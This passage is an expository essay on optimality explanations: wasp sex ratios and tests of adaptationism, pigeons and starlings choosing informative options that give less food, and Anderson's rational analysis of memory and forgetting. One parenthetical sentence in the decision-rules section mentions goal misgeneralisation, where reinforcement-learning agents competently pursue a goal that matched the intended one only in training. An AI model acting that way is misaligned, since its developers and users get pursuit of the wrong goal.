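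John Werren tested this kind of prediction in *Nasonia* in 1980 and found that second females produced a higher proportion of sons when their broods were relatively small. It is less clear how closely his data matched the calculated curve. Orzack and Sober collected three descriptions of the data from later books and reviews. One writer praised its "incredible precision", another pointed readers to the close fit but left some of the most deviant points off the graph, and the third saw "a great deal of scatter". There was no agreed measure of fit, so each writer could judge it by eye.

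Fig wasps suit Hamilton's model unusually well. The mothers crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and usually die there, and their offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters leave. A biologist can count the dead mothers and compare their number with the sex ratio of the brood. Allen Herre did this in Panama in the 1980s and found that the proportion of sons rose with the number of mothers, as Hamilton's model predicts. Species with a history of more inbreeding also produced fewer sons for a given number of mothers, as the correction for wasp inheritance predicts. Herre compared 13 species and found that wasps adjusted their sex ratios better in species where the number of mothers per fig regularly varied. This is expected if selection produced the adjustment, because selection can't improve a response to a situation that hardly ever arises.

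### What a wasp can perceive

Hamilton's formula uses the number of mothers on the patch, but a wasp can respond only to what it can detect. Hamilton had already worked out a case in which a second female arrives at a host with probability *p* and can tell that another wasp has been there, while the first female doesn't know whether anyone will follow her. The first female's best proportion of sons is *p*²/(1 + *p*)², and the second's is *p*/(1 + *p*)². If a second female arrives at one host in five, the first should produce about 3% sons and the second about 14%. When a second female does arrive, the first has produced too few sons, even though she made the best choice with the information she had.

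In *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation*, Shuker and West (2004) tested which signs of competition *Nasonia* females use to adjust their sex ratios. The females responded mainly to eggs that other wasps had laid, and less to the other wasps themselves. Two groups of females facing the same number of competitors could therefore produce different sex ratios if one group found more eggs. Shuker and West suggest that this could explain some of the variation that the original model does not.

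Field evidence also suggests that a female's sex ratio depends on her share of the eggs in a host, and not on how many females laid there or how closely related they were. It comes from *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, in which Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues used genetic markers to work out which wild *Nasonia* female had laid which eggs. The result fits the calculation for unequal broods. *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition* (Shuker, Pen and colleagues, 2005) extended the theory to hosts attacked at different times, when early sons may mate with some of the daughters before later sons emerge. In a test on *Nasonia*, sex ratios changed in the predicted directions.

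Biologists had separate evidence for these corrections, as they did for the route of the dung fly's sperm. Another prediction is that a mother who has mated with her brother will produce fewer sons than one who has mated with an unrelated male. *Nasonia* females don't make this adjustment, even in experiments with five mothers per patch, where the predicted difference is larger. The explanation may similarly be that they can't recognise a brother, but the main evidence for this is the failed prediction, as with male dung flies and virgins.

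A high proportion of sons doesn't establish that a mother has responded to competition, because she may be short of sperm. Unfertilised eggs become males, and Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues (2022), in *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp*, found that *Nasonia* females short of sperm produce more sons. Randomly assigning similar females to fresh hosts or hosts that already contain eggs avoids this problem, because both groups should have about the same amount of sperm.

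### Orzack and Sober's test of adaptationism

Gould and Lewontin complained that adaptationists can always replace a failed story with another. Orzack and Sober accept that this is possible for a single trait, but think biologists could still test adaptationism by counting how often optimality models succeed. For any trait, they distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

- selection played some role in its evolution;
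- selection was an important cause of it;
- selection is a sufficient explanation of it, and the trait is locally optimal, meaning that it is the best of the variants realistically available.

They define adaptationism as the view that the last claim is true of most traits above the molecular level.

Their test begins with a "censored" model, which includes selection but leaves out other influences such as mutation, migration and chance. If the model's numerical predictions fit the data to within sampling error, adding the other influences could not improve the fit much. Predicting only the direction of a trend is not enough, because selection could push a trait towards an optimum that it never reaches.

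The test also requires that individuals fit the model equally well. A population could match Fisher's prediction of 50% sons either because every mother produces equal numbers of sons and daughters or because half the mothers produce only sons and the other half only daughters. In the second case, selection alone doesn't explain why one mother differs from another.

Orzack and his colleagues applied these standards to 12 strains of *Nasonia*, each descended from a single female from the same population. They measured the proportion of sons produced by several females from each strain when laying alone, in a host that another wasp had already used, and alongside different numbers of other females. In most strains, the proportion changed in the predicted direction. The numerical fit was poor and differed significantly between strains. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection was an important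 cause of these sex ratios but that the ratios are not optimal.

The choice of statistical test affects this verdict. Under the formula, a lone mother should produce no sons, so a single son makes the error infinite in a standard goodness-of-fit test. Yet Hamilton had said that she needs enough sons to fertilise her daughters. For females laying in company, the researchers instead tested whether the 95% confidence interval for the rank correlation between observed and optimal sex ratios included 0.95, and it did not for any strain. This test avoids the infinite error, but random differences between broods also lower the correlation, and the 0.95 threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

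The digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus* also meets the standard in one New Hampshire population, where a female may dig her own nest or enter one that another female has dug. An optimality model accurately predicted the mix of digging and entering, and the females did not differ significantly in the mix they used. The same model failed for a population in Michigan. Orzack and Sober examined hundreds of studies and found only the work on these two species adequate for telling whether a trait is optimal or selection merely played an important role in its evolution. They thought that 40 or 50 suitable studies might settle the question, for instance if 45 out of 50 traits turned out to be optimal.

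Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher replied in 1996 that this test confuses a product with a process, because a trait may match the calculated optimum even if the selection described in the model didn't produce it. Other critics doubt that the results can be combined. It isn't clear what counts as one trait, so there is no well-defined population of traits to sample fairly, and different models cover different lengths of past time. These objections count against a general score for adaptationism more than against the wasp study, which showed that a good average can hide differences between mothers.

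The study did not establish why the strains differ. Orzack and Sober think the phenotypic gambit probably failed here because of the wasps' genetics, but they call this unproven. The strains might also differ in how well they detect other wasps' eggs.

### Equilibria, causes and trade-offs

Philosophers have used sex ratios to ask what kind of explanation an optimality model gives. Elliott Sober argued in 1983 that Fisher's explanation of equal sex ratios is an equilibrium explanation, which shows that a population would reach the same result from many different starting points. Selection favours producing whichever sex is scarce, so the population would end up near equal numbers whether males or females were scarce at first. Sober concluded that such explanations are not causal, because they don't identify the events that produced the result.

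In simulations of mating across a whole population, Hamilton disturbed the equilibrium by removing particular genetic types of female, in one run leaving almost none of the types that produced sons. The sex ratio still returned to 50%. In his simulations of two-mother patches, however, a population whose three available genotypes produced 10%, 20% and 30% sons could settle at 26.7% sons, although the stable proportion for freely varying strategies was about 21%. There was also an unstable equilibrium, so a population in which the gene for more sons began at a very high frequency would not have settled at 26.7%. Whether the starting point matters therefore depends on the genetics and has to be checked.

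Potochnik's *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality* treats an optimality model as a causal explanation that focuses on one part of the causal process. On this view, the best explanation includes the causes that interest the researcher, leaves out nothing that would greatly change the probability of the result, and is otherwise as general as possible. A biologist interested in how the environment shapes selection would then learn more from Hamilton's formula than from a full list of wasp genes, because the formula also covers mites and beetles in which brothers compete for mates. Potochnik disagrees with Lewontin's view that optimality models are shortcuts to be replaced once genetic information is available. She cites mathematical work showing that populations under constant selection, with enough time for many mutations, tend to reach an optimum or a stable strategy whatever their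 genetic system.

Collin Rice, in *Optimality Explanations*, objects that a model can predict accurately without representing what produced the result. Rice also denies that leaving out causes automatically makes a model more general, since a model with few variables may specify them so precisely that it applies to very few systems. For Rice, an optimality model explains by showing how the best strategy depends on constraints and trade-offs, and it leaves out the whole step-by-step history. In Hamilton's model, an egg that becomes a son can't become a daughter, and the number of mothers determines how much a son adds to his mother's reproductive success. Changing these features would change the stable proportion of sons. But Rice doesn't think a trade-off can be a cause, because it isn't an event in the wasps' past.

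Michael Strevens and James Woodward argue that causal accounts can include equilibrium explanations. Their case is plausible for the wasps, because if more mothers shared each patch for many generations, selection would favour more sons. The trade-off determines the size of that effect, even though it isn't an event. Rice's account describes the mathematics better, since the derivation of (*n* − 1)/2*n* contains no history. But explaining real wasps also requires the causal claim that selection acted on their ancestors in roughly this way.

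Holme (2025) is more sceptical, arguing in *The eureka fallacy of optimization* that optimality explanations are attractive partly because naming something that a system optimises gives people a particularly strong sense of understanding, whether or not any optimisation is taking place. Holme's example is the regular pattern in how often different words appear in a text. The linguist George Zipf attributed it to people using language efficiently, but Herbert Simon obtained a similar pattern from a model of random growth in which nobody was trying to achieve anything. Holme doesn't reject all optimality explanations, but says that anyone who gives one must "show that optimization is happening".

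For sex ratios, Fisher and Hamilton at least describe a process, since they say which parents leave more grandchildren and why. The differences between species that mate locally and species that disperse before mating are evidence that this process has operated. Neither argument describes what happens inside a wasp when she changes her sex ratio. *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation* compares gene activity in the heads of *Nasonia* females across three conditions, in which they laid eggs in the company of different numbers of other females. It reports no differences associated with the change in sex ratio and concludes that the explanation would have to come from studying the wasps' nervous systems.

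## Pigeons that choose the option with less food

Dung flies and wasps come fairly close to a calculated optimum in situations much like those their ancestors faced, but pigeons pecking at coloured lights in a laboratory can fall far short of one. In 2010 the psychologists Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall reported that pigeons preferred an option that gave food on 20% of trials to one that gave it on 50%. The obvious optimality model has these two choices as its strategy set and food per trial as its currency, so it predicts that a hungry bird will choose the 50% option.

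### The pigeon experiment

Stagner and Zentall used eight hungry pigeons. A pigeon started each trial by pecking a key in the middle of a panel. A white key then lit up on each side, and the bird chose one with a single peck. The chosen key changed colour for ten seconds, and then the bird either got food or did not.

The key on one side turned one colour on 20% of trials, and food always followed. On the remaining 80% it turned a different colour, and food never followed. A bird that chose this informative option therefore knew the outcome as soon as the colour appeared. The uninformative option also had two colours, but food followed each one half the time, so the bird had to wait to find out. Knowing early had no practical use, because the ten seconds had to pass either way.

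Each session mixed 20 choice trials with 40 trials on which only one side lit up, so every bird kept experiencing both options. By the twelfth session the pigeons chose the informative option 96.9% of the time. A bird that always chose it would give up 60% of the food it could have had.

When Stagner and Zentall swapped the sides of the panel, the pigeons learned to follow the informative option to its new place and chose it 87.5% of the time, so they were not just attached to one side. In a last test, the experimenters kept the overall chances of food the same but made the colours uninformative, so that food followed each colour of the 20% option one time in five. The pigeons now chose that option only 12.2% of the time. They could evidently tell 20% from 50%, and preferred 50% when the colours didn't signal whether food was coming. *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* (2017) describes a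 similar contrast. The birds earned an average of 91.5 rewards over five sessions without informative signals, when their choices roughly tracked the food on offer, but only 51.2 with them.

### The same preference in starlings

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, repeated the experiment with wild-caught starlings. The six birds in the analysis chose the informative option 99.9% of the time, and no bird fell below 99.8%. The experimenters then lowered that option's chance of giving food in steps. The preference did not change at 15% or 10%, although at 10% the birds were losing 80% of the available food. At 5% the average fell to about 75%, and the birds varied so much that this was not reliably different from chance. When the option never gave food, the birds abandoned it.

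The starlings understood the signals. When they could choose directly between colours, they chose the colour that always led to food over the uncertain ones on more than 80% of trials, and chose the colour that never led to food on about 5%.

In *Testing the Boundaries of "Paradoxical" Predictions*, Fortes, Vasconcelos and Machado (2018) varied how long pigeons had to wait after a signal that no food was coming. They lengthened the wait each time the birds preferred the informative option, until it reached at least 200 seconds. The pigeons still preferred the informative option when the other gave 35 times more food.

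Other species are less consistent. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* lists humans and a range of mammals and birds that will choose advance information they can't use. But adult humans showed no such preference in the experiments reported in *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors* (Stagner, Edwards and colleagues, 2020), and in several studies rats showed it only once the signals lasted about 30 seconds.

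### What changes if the bird can leave

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik attribute the preference to a difference between the cage and the wild. A wild bird gives up once its prey has certainly escaped and looks for something else. Since it hardly ever waits for food that it knows isn't coming, selection has had little opportunity to favour birds that count such waits against an option.

Let *s* be the time spent searching before each choice, *t* the wait afterwards and *p* the probability of food. A bird that must always wait gains food at the rate

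*R* = *p* / (*s* + *t*)

If it learns the outcome at once and can leave after bad news, it waits only on the fraction *p* of occasions when food is coming:

*R* = *p* / (*s* + *pt*)

The table gives the rates for a search time of 1 and a wait of 10.

| Option | Bird must wait | Bird can leave after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Informative, 20% | 0.2/11 = 0.018 | 0.2/(1 + 2) = 0.067 |
| Uninformative, 50% | 0.5/11 = 0.045 | 0.5/11 = 0.045 |

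The uninformative option has the same rate in both columns because it gives the bird no information to act on. With these numbers, a preference that reduces the bird's food by 60% in the cage would increase it by almost half in the wild.

However, this works only if searching is quick. With a wait of 10, a bird that is free to leave does better with the informative option only when *s* is below about 3.3. If *s* were 25, the number of seconds between trials in the starling experiment, the uninformative option would give this bird nearly twice as much food. If the chance of food falls to 10%, as it did for the starlings, *s* has to be below 1.25 for the informative option to be better.

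Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore also need to assume that birds ignore search time when they compare two options. They take this assumption from learning theory. On some accounts, a signal's attractiveness depends on how much food the animal expects when the signal is present, relative to how much it expects in the surroundings as a whole. The expectation for the surroundings is the same for both options, so it cancels out when the bird compares them. The informative option then has a value of 0.2/2 = 0.1 and the other has a value of 0.5/10 = 0.05, and the bird prefers the informative option however rarely it gives food.

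This explains the choices better than the first assumption alone, but it is a claim about how birds learn. A bird that ignored search time would sometimes choose badly in the wild too, because the preference would maximise its gains only where prey is quick to find. The calculation also predicts the direction of the preference but not its strength. If the birds divided their choices in proportion to 0.1 and 0.05, they would take the informative option two-thirds of the time, but they take it nearly always.

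### Rival explanations

Psychologists have other explanations that don't rely on how pigeons live in the wild. One is conditioned reinforcement, in which a signal that reliably comes before food becomes rewarding in itself. On this account, the pigeon chooses the option that sometimes shows it the colour signalling food, and how often that colour appears matters little. Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016) found support for this in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*. They reduced the frequency of the colour from 50% of trials to 25% and then 12.5%, and the pigeons still strongly preferred that option.

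Stagner and Zentall suggested that the good signal is especially powerful because it contrasts with what the bird expects. A bird that has chosen the informative option expects food 20% of the time. The good colour raises this by 80 points, to 100%, while the bad colour lowers it by only 20 points, to 0%. The colours of the uninformative option don't change the bird's expectation.

A preference for information does not seem to explain the birds' choices. By the usual measure, news about a 50–50 outcome carries one bit of information, and news about a 20–80 outcome carries about 0.72. The preference for the informative option should therefore be weaker when it gives food 20% of the time than when it gives food 50% of the time. But pigeons in an earlier experiment chose a 50% informative option over a 75% uninformative one only 69% of the time. Stagner and Zentall found a much stronger preference,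 96.9%, for a 20% informative option. The uninformative options also differed, so this is not a clean comparison.

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik tested the contrast and foraging explanations against each other in three more groups of starlings. A control group had the standard task and chose the informative option 97.9% of the time. For an omission group, they removed the good signal, so a bird could tell food was coming only from the absence of the bad signal. If the preference came from excitement at a conspicuous good signal, it should have disappeared. These birds preferred the uninformative option at first, but they switched after a few sessions and ended up choosing the informative option 97.7% of the time.

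The synchronous group still got both signals, but only at the end of the ten seconds. The informative option left these birds uncertain for as long as the other option did, and they chose it less than 1% of the time.

The synchronous result is the strongest evidence for the foraging explanation, because the signals were as reliable as before and the good one was as surprising. The change removed the wait once bad news was certain. In the model, birds do not count this time when they choose. The omission result is weaker evidence against contrast, since birds may learn to treat the absence of the bad signal as good news, and their slow start suggests that a visible signal helps.

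Conditioned reinforcement is harder to rule out. A signal that comes ten seconds after a choice may reward that choice less, which would also explain the synchronous group. Conditioned reinforcement and the foraging model also both predict indifference when the uninformative option always gives food and the informative one gives it half the time, and pigeons indeed show no preference for the better option. The two accounts may both be right. Conditioned reinforcement describes how a bird comes to choose as it does, and the foraging model proposes why selection produced a learning process that works this way, much as fear and avoiding death both explain the vole's caution.

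It is also unclear whether birds disregard the bad signal. Some experiments have found that pigeons attend to it and that it inhibits their responses. Fortes, Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *The paradoxical effect of low reward probabilities in suboptimal choice*, studied this by sometimes giving pigeons food after the bad signal. The informative option then gave more food, but the pigeons valued it less. The foraging model can explain this. A bird that disregards the bad signal counts one reward for every ten seconds of waiting. If food follows that signal 10% of the time and the bird starts to count those waits, the rate falls to 0.28 rewards per ten seconds.

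To fit the data, Fortes and colleagues added a function for how likely a bird is to engage with a signal, given how often food follows it. They tried a gradual and an all-or-none version, and the gradual one fit. It worked equally well in a different model, based on how animals discount delayed rewards. The experiment therefore supports the idea that birds disregard hopeless signals more than it supports the foraging model.

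### Selection acts on decision rules

John McNamara and Alasdair Houston argued in 2009 that biologists should model the evolution of the mechanisms that produce behaviour and look for simple mechanisms that do well in complex environments. On this view, calculating the best behaviour for the two-key task alone is the wrong way to model a pigeon, because selection favoured rules that did well on average across the situations pigeons usually met.

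Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, add that several rules may perform about equally well in the environment where they evolved but very differently in a new one. A biologist could not then work out which rule an animal has by calculating the optimum for the wild, but might be able to with a laboratory task. For example, a starling that counted every second of waiting and one that ignored waits after bad news would behave alike if neither ever had to wait after bad news.

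Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, collect other cases in which a sensible rule may look irrational in a simplified experiment. For example, birds, insects and fish prefer a food source that they learned about when hungry to one that they learned about when well fed, even if the second is more profitable. In simulations, this bias evolves where conditions change slowly between rich and poor, the best food differs between the two, and the animal can't see which condition it is in. Low reserves are then a clue that times are bad, and choosing well matters most in bad times. (Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also go wrong in new situations, by competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.)

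In *Evolved Psychological Mechanisms as Constraints on Optimization*, Vasconcelos, González and Macías describe selection, not the pigeon, as the optimiser. They expect selection to produce general learning processes rather than a special rule for each problem. This makes the behaviour in the cage easier to understand, but it also means that we can't use an optimality model to predict it without knowing a lot about how pigeons learn.

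### Can a past environment excuse any failure?

Gould and Lewontin's complaint that one adaptive story can easily be replaced with another applies here too, because a biologist with enough imagination could invent a past environment in which almost any mistake would have made sense.

The worry is justified for some proposals. Many animals will choose one piece of a favourite food over the same piece plus something they like less. Zentall suggested that they average the two items. Vasconcelos and colleagues object that it is unclear when averaging would be an advantage, or how an animal would select this rule over its others. Pinheiro de Carvalho, Santos and colleagues consider some of Zentall's proposed rules reasonable and testable, and others confused or even inconsistent.

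The foraging explanation of the two-key task has better support, because its predictions could have failed when they were tested. If birds ignore the signal for no food because they would normally leave, they should leave when they can. Fortes, Machado and Vasconcelos (2017), in *Do pigeons (columba livia) use information about the absence of food appropriately?*, gave pigeons a way to escape from that signal. They predicted more escapes when the gaps between trials were longer and when the signals lasted longer, and two experiments supported both predictions. Vasconcelos, Machado and Pandeirada (2018), who include one of the model's originators, reviewed the tests of the model and concluded that all its assumptions and predictions had held up. That is a little generous, because the model predicts a preference for the informative option at any chance of food above zero, whereas the starlings'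 preference had become unreliable at 5%.

These experiments show how living birds respond to bad news, but not what conditions their ancestors faced. A pigeon could learn to escape from a useless signal within its own lifetime, regardless of past selection. The historical claim needs evidence from outside the laboratory. Field workers could measure how soon a hunting bird knows that its prey has escaped, whether it then leaves, and how long it takes to find the next item. If a starling's search usually lasts more than a third as long as a chase, choosing prey it catches 20% of the time over prey it catches 50% of the time would be a mistake in the wild too, even with perfect information about whether a chase will succeed. The biologists who studied dung flies had measurements of this kind before they drew conclusions about selection.

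Comparisons between species could also help if the predictions are made first. Fawcett and colleagues say that an evolutionary model of a bias should identify the species and circumstances in which the bias will be strongest. Rats show the preference under narrower conditions than pigeons do. An explanation that predicted this difference from how the two animals find food would be much more convincing than one that adjusted its assumptions about rats' past environment to fit the result. Fawcett and colleagues also suggest experimental evolution in fruit flies, nematode worms or other animals with short generations. If researchers could find such a species with the pigeons' preference, they could keep some populations where animals can leave after a signal that no food is coming, and others where they always have to wait. The preference should weaken over generations in the populations that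 have to wait.

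## Human forgetting and the statistics of the environment

The foraging explanation of the pigeons' choices depends on how quickly wild birds find prey, which the laboratory experiments did not measure. Rational analysis, John Anderson's method for explaining human cognition, proposed around 1990, makes describing the environment a separate step. Its best-known result concerns forgetting, which most people regard as a defect. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, Anderson and Schooler (1991) argue that any system with a huge store of items must fail to retrieve some of them, because keeping everything readily available would take too many resources. Such a system does best if the items a person is most likely to need now are the easiest to retrieve.

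### Rational analysis step by step

Anderson's method has six steps:

1. Specify the goal of the cognitive system.
2. Describe the environment to which the system is adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computational limits.
4. Derive the behaviour that best achieves the goal, given the environment and the limits.
5. Compare this behaviour with the results of experiments.
6. If they disagree, revise the assumptions and start again.

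The goal provides the currency of an optimality model, and the computational limits are its constraints. In *Is human cognition adaptive?*, Anderson claims that the predictions come from the statistics of the environment rather than from assumptions about the structure of the mind. If so, a psychologist could predict behaviour without first discovering the mental mechanisms behind it, which are hard to observe.

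For memory, the goal is to retrieve useful information without wasting effort. Let *p* be the probability that a person needs a particular memory now, which Anderson calls its need probability. Let *G* be the gain from retrieving a memory that turns out to be needed, and *C* the cost of considering one. The person should consider the most probable memories first and stop when

*pG* < *C*

If the benefit of a successful retrieval is 50 times the effort of considering one memory, the search should stop when the need probability *p* falls below 2%. A memory below that level is effectively forgotten, although a better cue could raise its *p* again.

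Anderson and Schooler claim only that the results of human memory resemble those of a correct statistical inference. They don't claim that the brain searches a list one item at a time or calculates probabilities. Many memories could compete at once, with more resources going to the more probable ones.

### Headlines, speech to children and e-mail

Anderson and Schooler could not record every demand on people's memory, so they used three partial records. One was *New York Times* headlines from 1986 and 1987. When "Qaddafi" appears in a headline, a reader has to remember who he is to decide whether to read the article. They also used transcripts of adults talking to children, who must retrieve the meaning of each word, and nearly five years of Anderson's e-mail, in which each message required him to remember something about the sender.

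They took 100 days of headlines, noted when each word appeared, and checked whether it appeared again on day 101. Repeating this for many words and dates gave the probability that a word would appear the next day, given any pattern of past use. They did the same for speech, using 100 utterances instead of 100 days.

A headline word that had appeared on 20 of the last 100 days had about a 20% chance of appearing the next day. In speech to children, the equivalent figure was about 15%, because new words kept entering the conversation.

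The effect of recency was less obvious. If *t* is the number of days since a word last appeared in a headline, the odds of its appearing today are approximately

odds = 0.142 × *t*^(−0.73)

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here the odds follow a power function of time, so they fall more and more slowly. They drop by 40% between one day and two days, but by only about 2% between 30 days and 31. Many people expect forgetting to be exponential, like radioactive decay, in which the same fraction disappears every day. The table compares the power function with an exponential that has the same values at one day and ten days.

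| Days since the word last appeared | Probability today (power function) | Probability today (exponential) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 30 | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 0.5% | about 1 in 750 million |

Speech and e-mail also followed power functions, with exponents of −0.77 and −0.83.

Laboratory forgetting has a similar shape. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the classic measurements in 1885, after learning lists of nonsense syllables and relearning them after delays of between 20 minutes and 31 days. He recorded his savings, the percentage by which earlier learning reduced the work of relearning. Anderson and Schooler found that a power function of the delay in hours, *T*, fitted his results well:

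savings = 47.6 × *T*^(−0.126)

This gives savings of 48% after an hour, 32% after a day and 21% after 31 days. An exponential fitted badly.

The most surprising match was in the effect of spacing. In a 1976 experiment, Arthur Glenberg showed people pairs of words twice, varying the gap between presentations, and then tested them. People remembered more with a short gap if the test came soon after the second presentation, but more with a long gap if the test came much later.

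Anderson and Schooler found the same pattern in all three records among words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days. In the headlines, the odds of another appearance fell with an exponent of −0.49 when the two appearances were close together and −0.20 when they were far apart. A likely reason is that a word that appears twice in one week and then disappears belonged to a news story that has ended, whereas a word that appears twice over two months is more likely to be in steady use.

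According to Anderson and Schooler, no existing theory of memory had correctly predicted the effects of practice, delay and spacing together. However, the headline curve is much steeper than the forgetting curve. When the delay becomes ten times longer, the odds of a word appearing in a headline fall by 81%, but Ebbinghaus's savings fall by only 25%. Anderson and Schooler reply that their theory predicts the shape of the curve, not its exponent. They assume that recall time and the odds of recall are both power functions of need odds, with an exponent that can vary. This is reasonable, but it lets researchers fit the exponent after seeing the data.

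### Larger data sets

Several later data sets have similar patterns. Thorsten Pachur and colleagues asked 40 people to record their social contacts for 100 days. The probability of meeting someone again rose linearly with the number of past meetings and fell roughly as a power function of the time since the last one.

In 2023 Anderson, Schooler and others examined tweets from popular sources and comments on popular Reddit forums. The statistics of the two were very similar and consistent with the earlier results. But the larger data set also revealed details that none of the existing mathematical models of memory they tried predicted well, so they built a new one. It included the span of time over which an item had occurred as an important variable, and it did better on both the online data and a wide range of memory experiments. The simple power function therefore seems to be a good approximation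 to a more complicated pattern.

More recent research tries to remove the free exponent. *A More Rational Theory of Memory?* describes an algorithm that uses statistics from Twitter and Reddit to predict, before an experiment begins, how quickly people will recognise items they saw earlier in the experiment. The algorithm makes retrieval time proportional to 1/√*p*, where *p* is the item's probability, so an item that is four times as probable should take half as long to retrieve.

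A law of this form follows if making one memory faster to retrieve makes others slower. Let *t*ᵢ be the retrieval time for item *i*. If the total speed, Σ 1/*t*ᵢ, is fixed, then the average time, Σ *p*ᵢ*t*ᵢ, is smallest when every *t*ᵢ is proportional to 1/√*p*ᵢ. For the headline words, a delay ten times as long should make retrieval take about 2.3 times as long. This prediction could easily be false, so it is a better test than a prediction about shape alone.

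Omnicuris' *environmental patterns predict memory performance* summarises a February 2026 paper on this approach by Anderson and colleagues. It reports a high correlation between the environmental probability of words and how fluently people recognised them. The algorithm also predicted results from other kinds of experiment. A high correlation alone is not strong support for the square-root law, since many other formulas that predict faster recognition of more probable words would also produce one. The decisive test is to compare the law with those formulas.

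### Evolution, learning or coincidence

Anderson and Schooler believe that memory is structured as it is because the environment has a similar structure, but they accept that the match could be accidental. If it isn't, natural selection might have fitted memory to the environment over many generations, or each person's memory might adjust to the environment during their lifetime.

Forgetting can adjust to the environment to some extent within half an hour. In *Need probability affects retention* (1997), Richard Anderson (not John), Tweney and colleagues asked 20 students to remember three numbers while reading other numbers aloud for 1 to 16 seconds. Some trials ended with a test and others with the message "no test". For half the students, the probability of a test rose from 29% after the shortest delay to 100% after the longest. For the others, it fell by the same amount. Students who were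 more likely to face a test after a long delay forgot more slowly.

In a second experiment, with 30 students, the probability of a test either fell as the delay grew or stayed constant. The two groups' rates of forgetting differed only in the later trials, as one would expect if the students were gradually learning the probabilities. Richard Anderson and colleagues suspect that the students secretly rehearsed the numbers when they expected a late test, although the students said they couldn't. The experiments show that expectations affect how much people remember, but this may be due to deliberate rehearsal rather than a change in how memories fade.

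A power function fit best in every condition, and Richard Anderson and colleagues took this as a sign that adaptation changes the rate of forgetting but not its basic form. However, they compared the functions using averages across students, which can be misleading. Suppose half of a group forget 50% of what they still remember each day, and the other half forget 10%. Each person's forgetting is exponential, but the group's average falls by 30% on the first day and by only 10% on the eleventh, so the averaged curve looks rather like a power function.

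A mixture of this kind could also produce the curve in the headlines, where some words disappear quickly and others keep returning. A reader who doesn't know which kind a word is should still gradually lower their estimate of the odds that it will reappear, so the environmental curve is a sound guide to what the reader will need. But mixtures are so common that memory and newspapers could show similar curves without one causing the other. Ebbinghaus tested only himself, so differences between people can't explain his curve, though differences between the items he learned might. The spacing effect is a more specific pattern, so it is better evidence against coincidence.

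Stevens, Marewski and colleagues (2016), in *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*, tried to separate selection from learning by studying another species. They used 19 years of observations of wild chimpanzees in Uganda, who travel in groups that keep splitting and merging. The probability that two chimpanzees would be together rose with the number of recent days they had spent together, and fell as a power function of the days since their last contact. They then combined data from three older experiments in which captive chimpanzees had to remember an object and pick it out after a delay. A power function fitted the chimpanzees' forgetting better than an exponential did.

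Captive chimpanzees usually live with the same companions all the time, so they can't have learned this pattern from seeing companions come and go. Stevens and colleagues conclude that natural selection can match memory to the environment. The argument is suggestive, but captive animals also encounter foods, keepers and noises, which might recur in a similar pattern. Chimpanzees and humans might also share a forgetting curve because they inherited it from a common ancestor, whatever its original cause.

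Species with different patterns of social contact could provide better evidence. Baboons stay in one group, so time since last contact should not predict future contact in the same way. If social contact shaped memory, their forgetting curve should also differ. Experimenters could also raise animals in surroundings where things recur on an unusual schedule. A forgetting curve that changed to match the schedule would be evidence of learning, while one that still matched the species' natural environment would favour selection. If baboons forgot as chimpanzees do, and upbringing made no difference, the case for coincidence or some general property of nervous systems would be much stronger.

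### The dispute over Bayesian models

Rational analysis became the basis for many models that treat perception and reasoning as statistical inference. They use Bayes's theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E*:

*P*(*H* given *E*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* given *H*) / *P*(*E*)

*P*(*H*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is considered. *P*(*E* given *H*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To turn probabilities into decisions, a model also needs a utility function, which specifies how good or bad each outcome would be.

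Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, use a cancer test to show how much the correct answer can depend on the prior. The test detects 99.5% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If 0.5% of people like the patient have cancer, a positive result means a 33% chance of cancer. If a third of them do, it means a 98% chance. Medical researchers can estimate this prior by counting cases, but psychologists often have to guess what prior a person brings to a task.

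Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected in 2011 that Bayesian modellers seldom base their assumptions about the environment on measurements. They also thought ignoring evidence about mental processes left the models with too few constraints. They compared this approach with behaviourism, which tried to explain behaviour without describing anything inside the mind. They wanted psychologists to keep Bayesian methods and combine them with research on mechanisms.

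Bowers and Davis are more hostile, arguing that modellers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the utility function until almost any behaviour looks nearly optimal. This is close to Gould and Lewontin's complaint about adaptive stories. They also object that modellers rarely compare their theories with simpler ones. People do many tasks fairly well, so a theory that they are optimal and a theory that they use a decent rule of thumb will often make similar predictions. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that researchers who mainly study tasks people do well, and choose a new model for each one, will probably overestimate how rational people are.

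An experiment on everyday predictions illustrates the difficulty. In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to estimate quantities such as how long a man would live, given his present age. The typical answers were close to the Bayesian optimum calculated with priors from real statistics. But in 2008 Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Homaei showed that the group results would look much the same if each person remembered only two examples and used a simple rule. This account also fitted the variation between people better. As with the strains of wasps, individuals who were some way from the optimum produced a near-optimal average.

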